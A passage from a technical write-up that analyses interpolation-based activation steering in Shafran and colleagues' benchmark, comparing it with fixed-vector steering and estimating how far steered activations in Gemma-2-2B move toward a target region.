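Every completion in the benchmark also began with the same three words. The model has the same activation x₀ at the last of those words each time, and interpolation changes it to x₀ + α(μ − x₀). Because μ and x₀ are both fixed, adding the fixed vector α(μ − x₀) would have had the same effect at that token.

For a source with many starting points and mean m, interpolation splits into two parts:

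x' = x + α(μ − m) − α(x − m)

Like the affine maps described earlier, this is difference-in-means steering plus a correction, which is the last term. A fixed vector can reproduce everything except the correction, which is zero when there is only one starting point.

If steering continues while the model writes, later tokens start from different activations, so the last term has some effect. But Shafran and colleagues sampled each token only from the most probable candidates that together made up 30 per cent of the probability, so the eight completions at each strength were probably similar. Their benchmark compares ways of moving text from one neutral opening towards many concepts, whereas the case against a fixed vector concerns moving many different prompts towards one target.

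### Whether the steered activations reached the region

Shafran and colleagues rated the text but did not measure whether the steered activations entered the region whose centroid was the target. They could have checked this by comparing the MFA's region probabilities for each activation before and after steering, and relating any change to the concept ratings.

Another of their measurements gives a rough idea of how far an activation would have to move. As a baseline for the MFA, they replaced each of 10 million Wikipedia activations with the nearest of 32,000 cluster centres. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B, the average squared error was 5.97 per coordinate. Each activation has 2,304 coordinates, so a typical one lies about 117 units from its nearest centre.

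An activation that started 200 units from a centroid would be within 117 units of it at α = 0.42. At α = 0.8 it would be only 40 units away, much closer than ordinary activations usually are. Weak interpolation could therefore leave an activation outside the region, while strong interpolation could move it to a central point that the model almost never produces by itself. Concept ratings can be high in either case, because text can change in the intended direction before the activation reaches the region.
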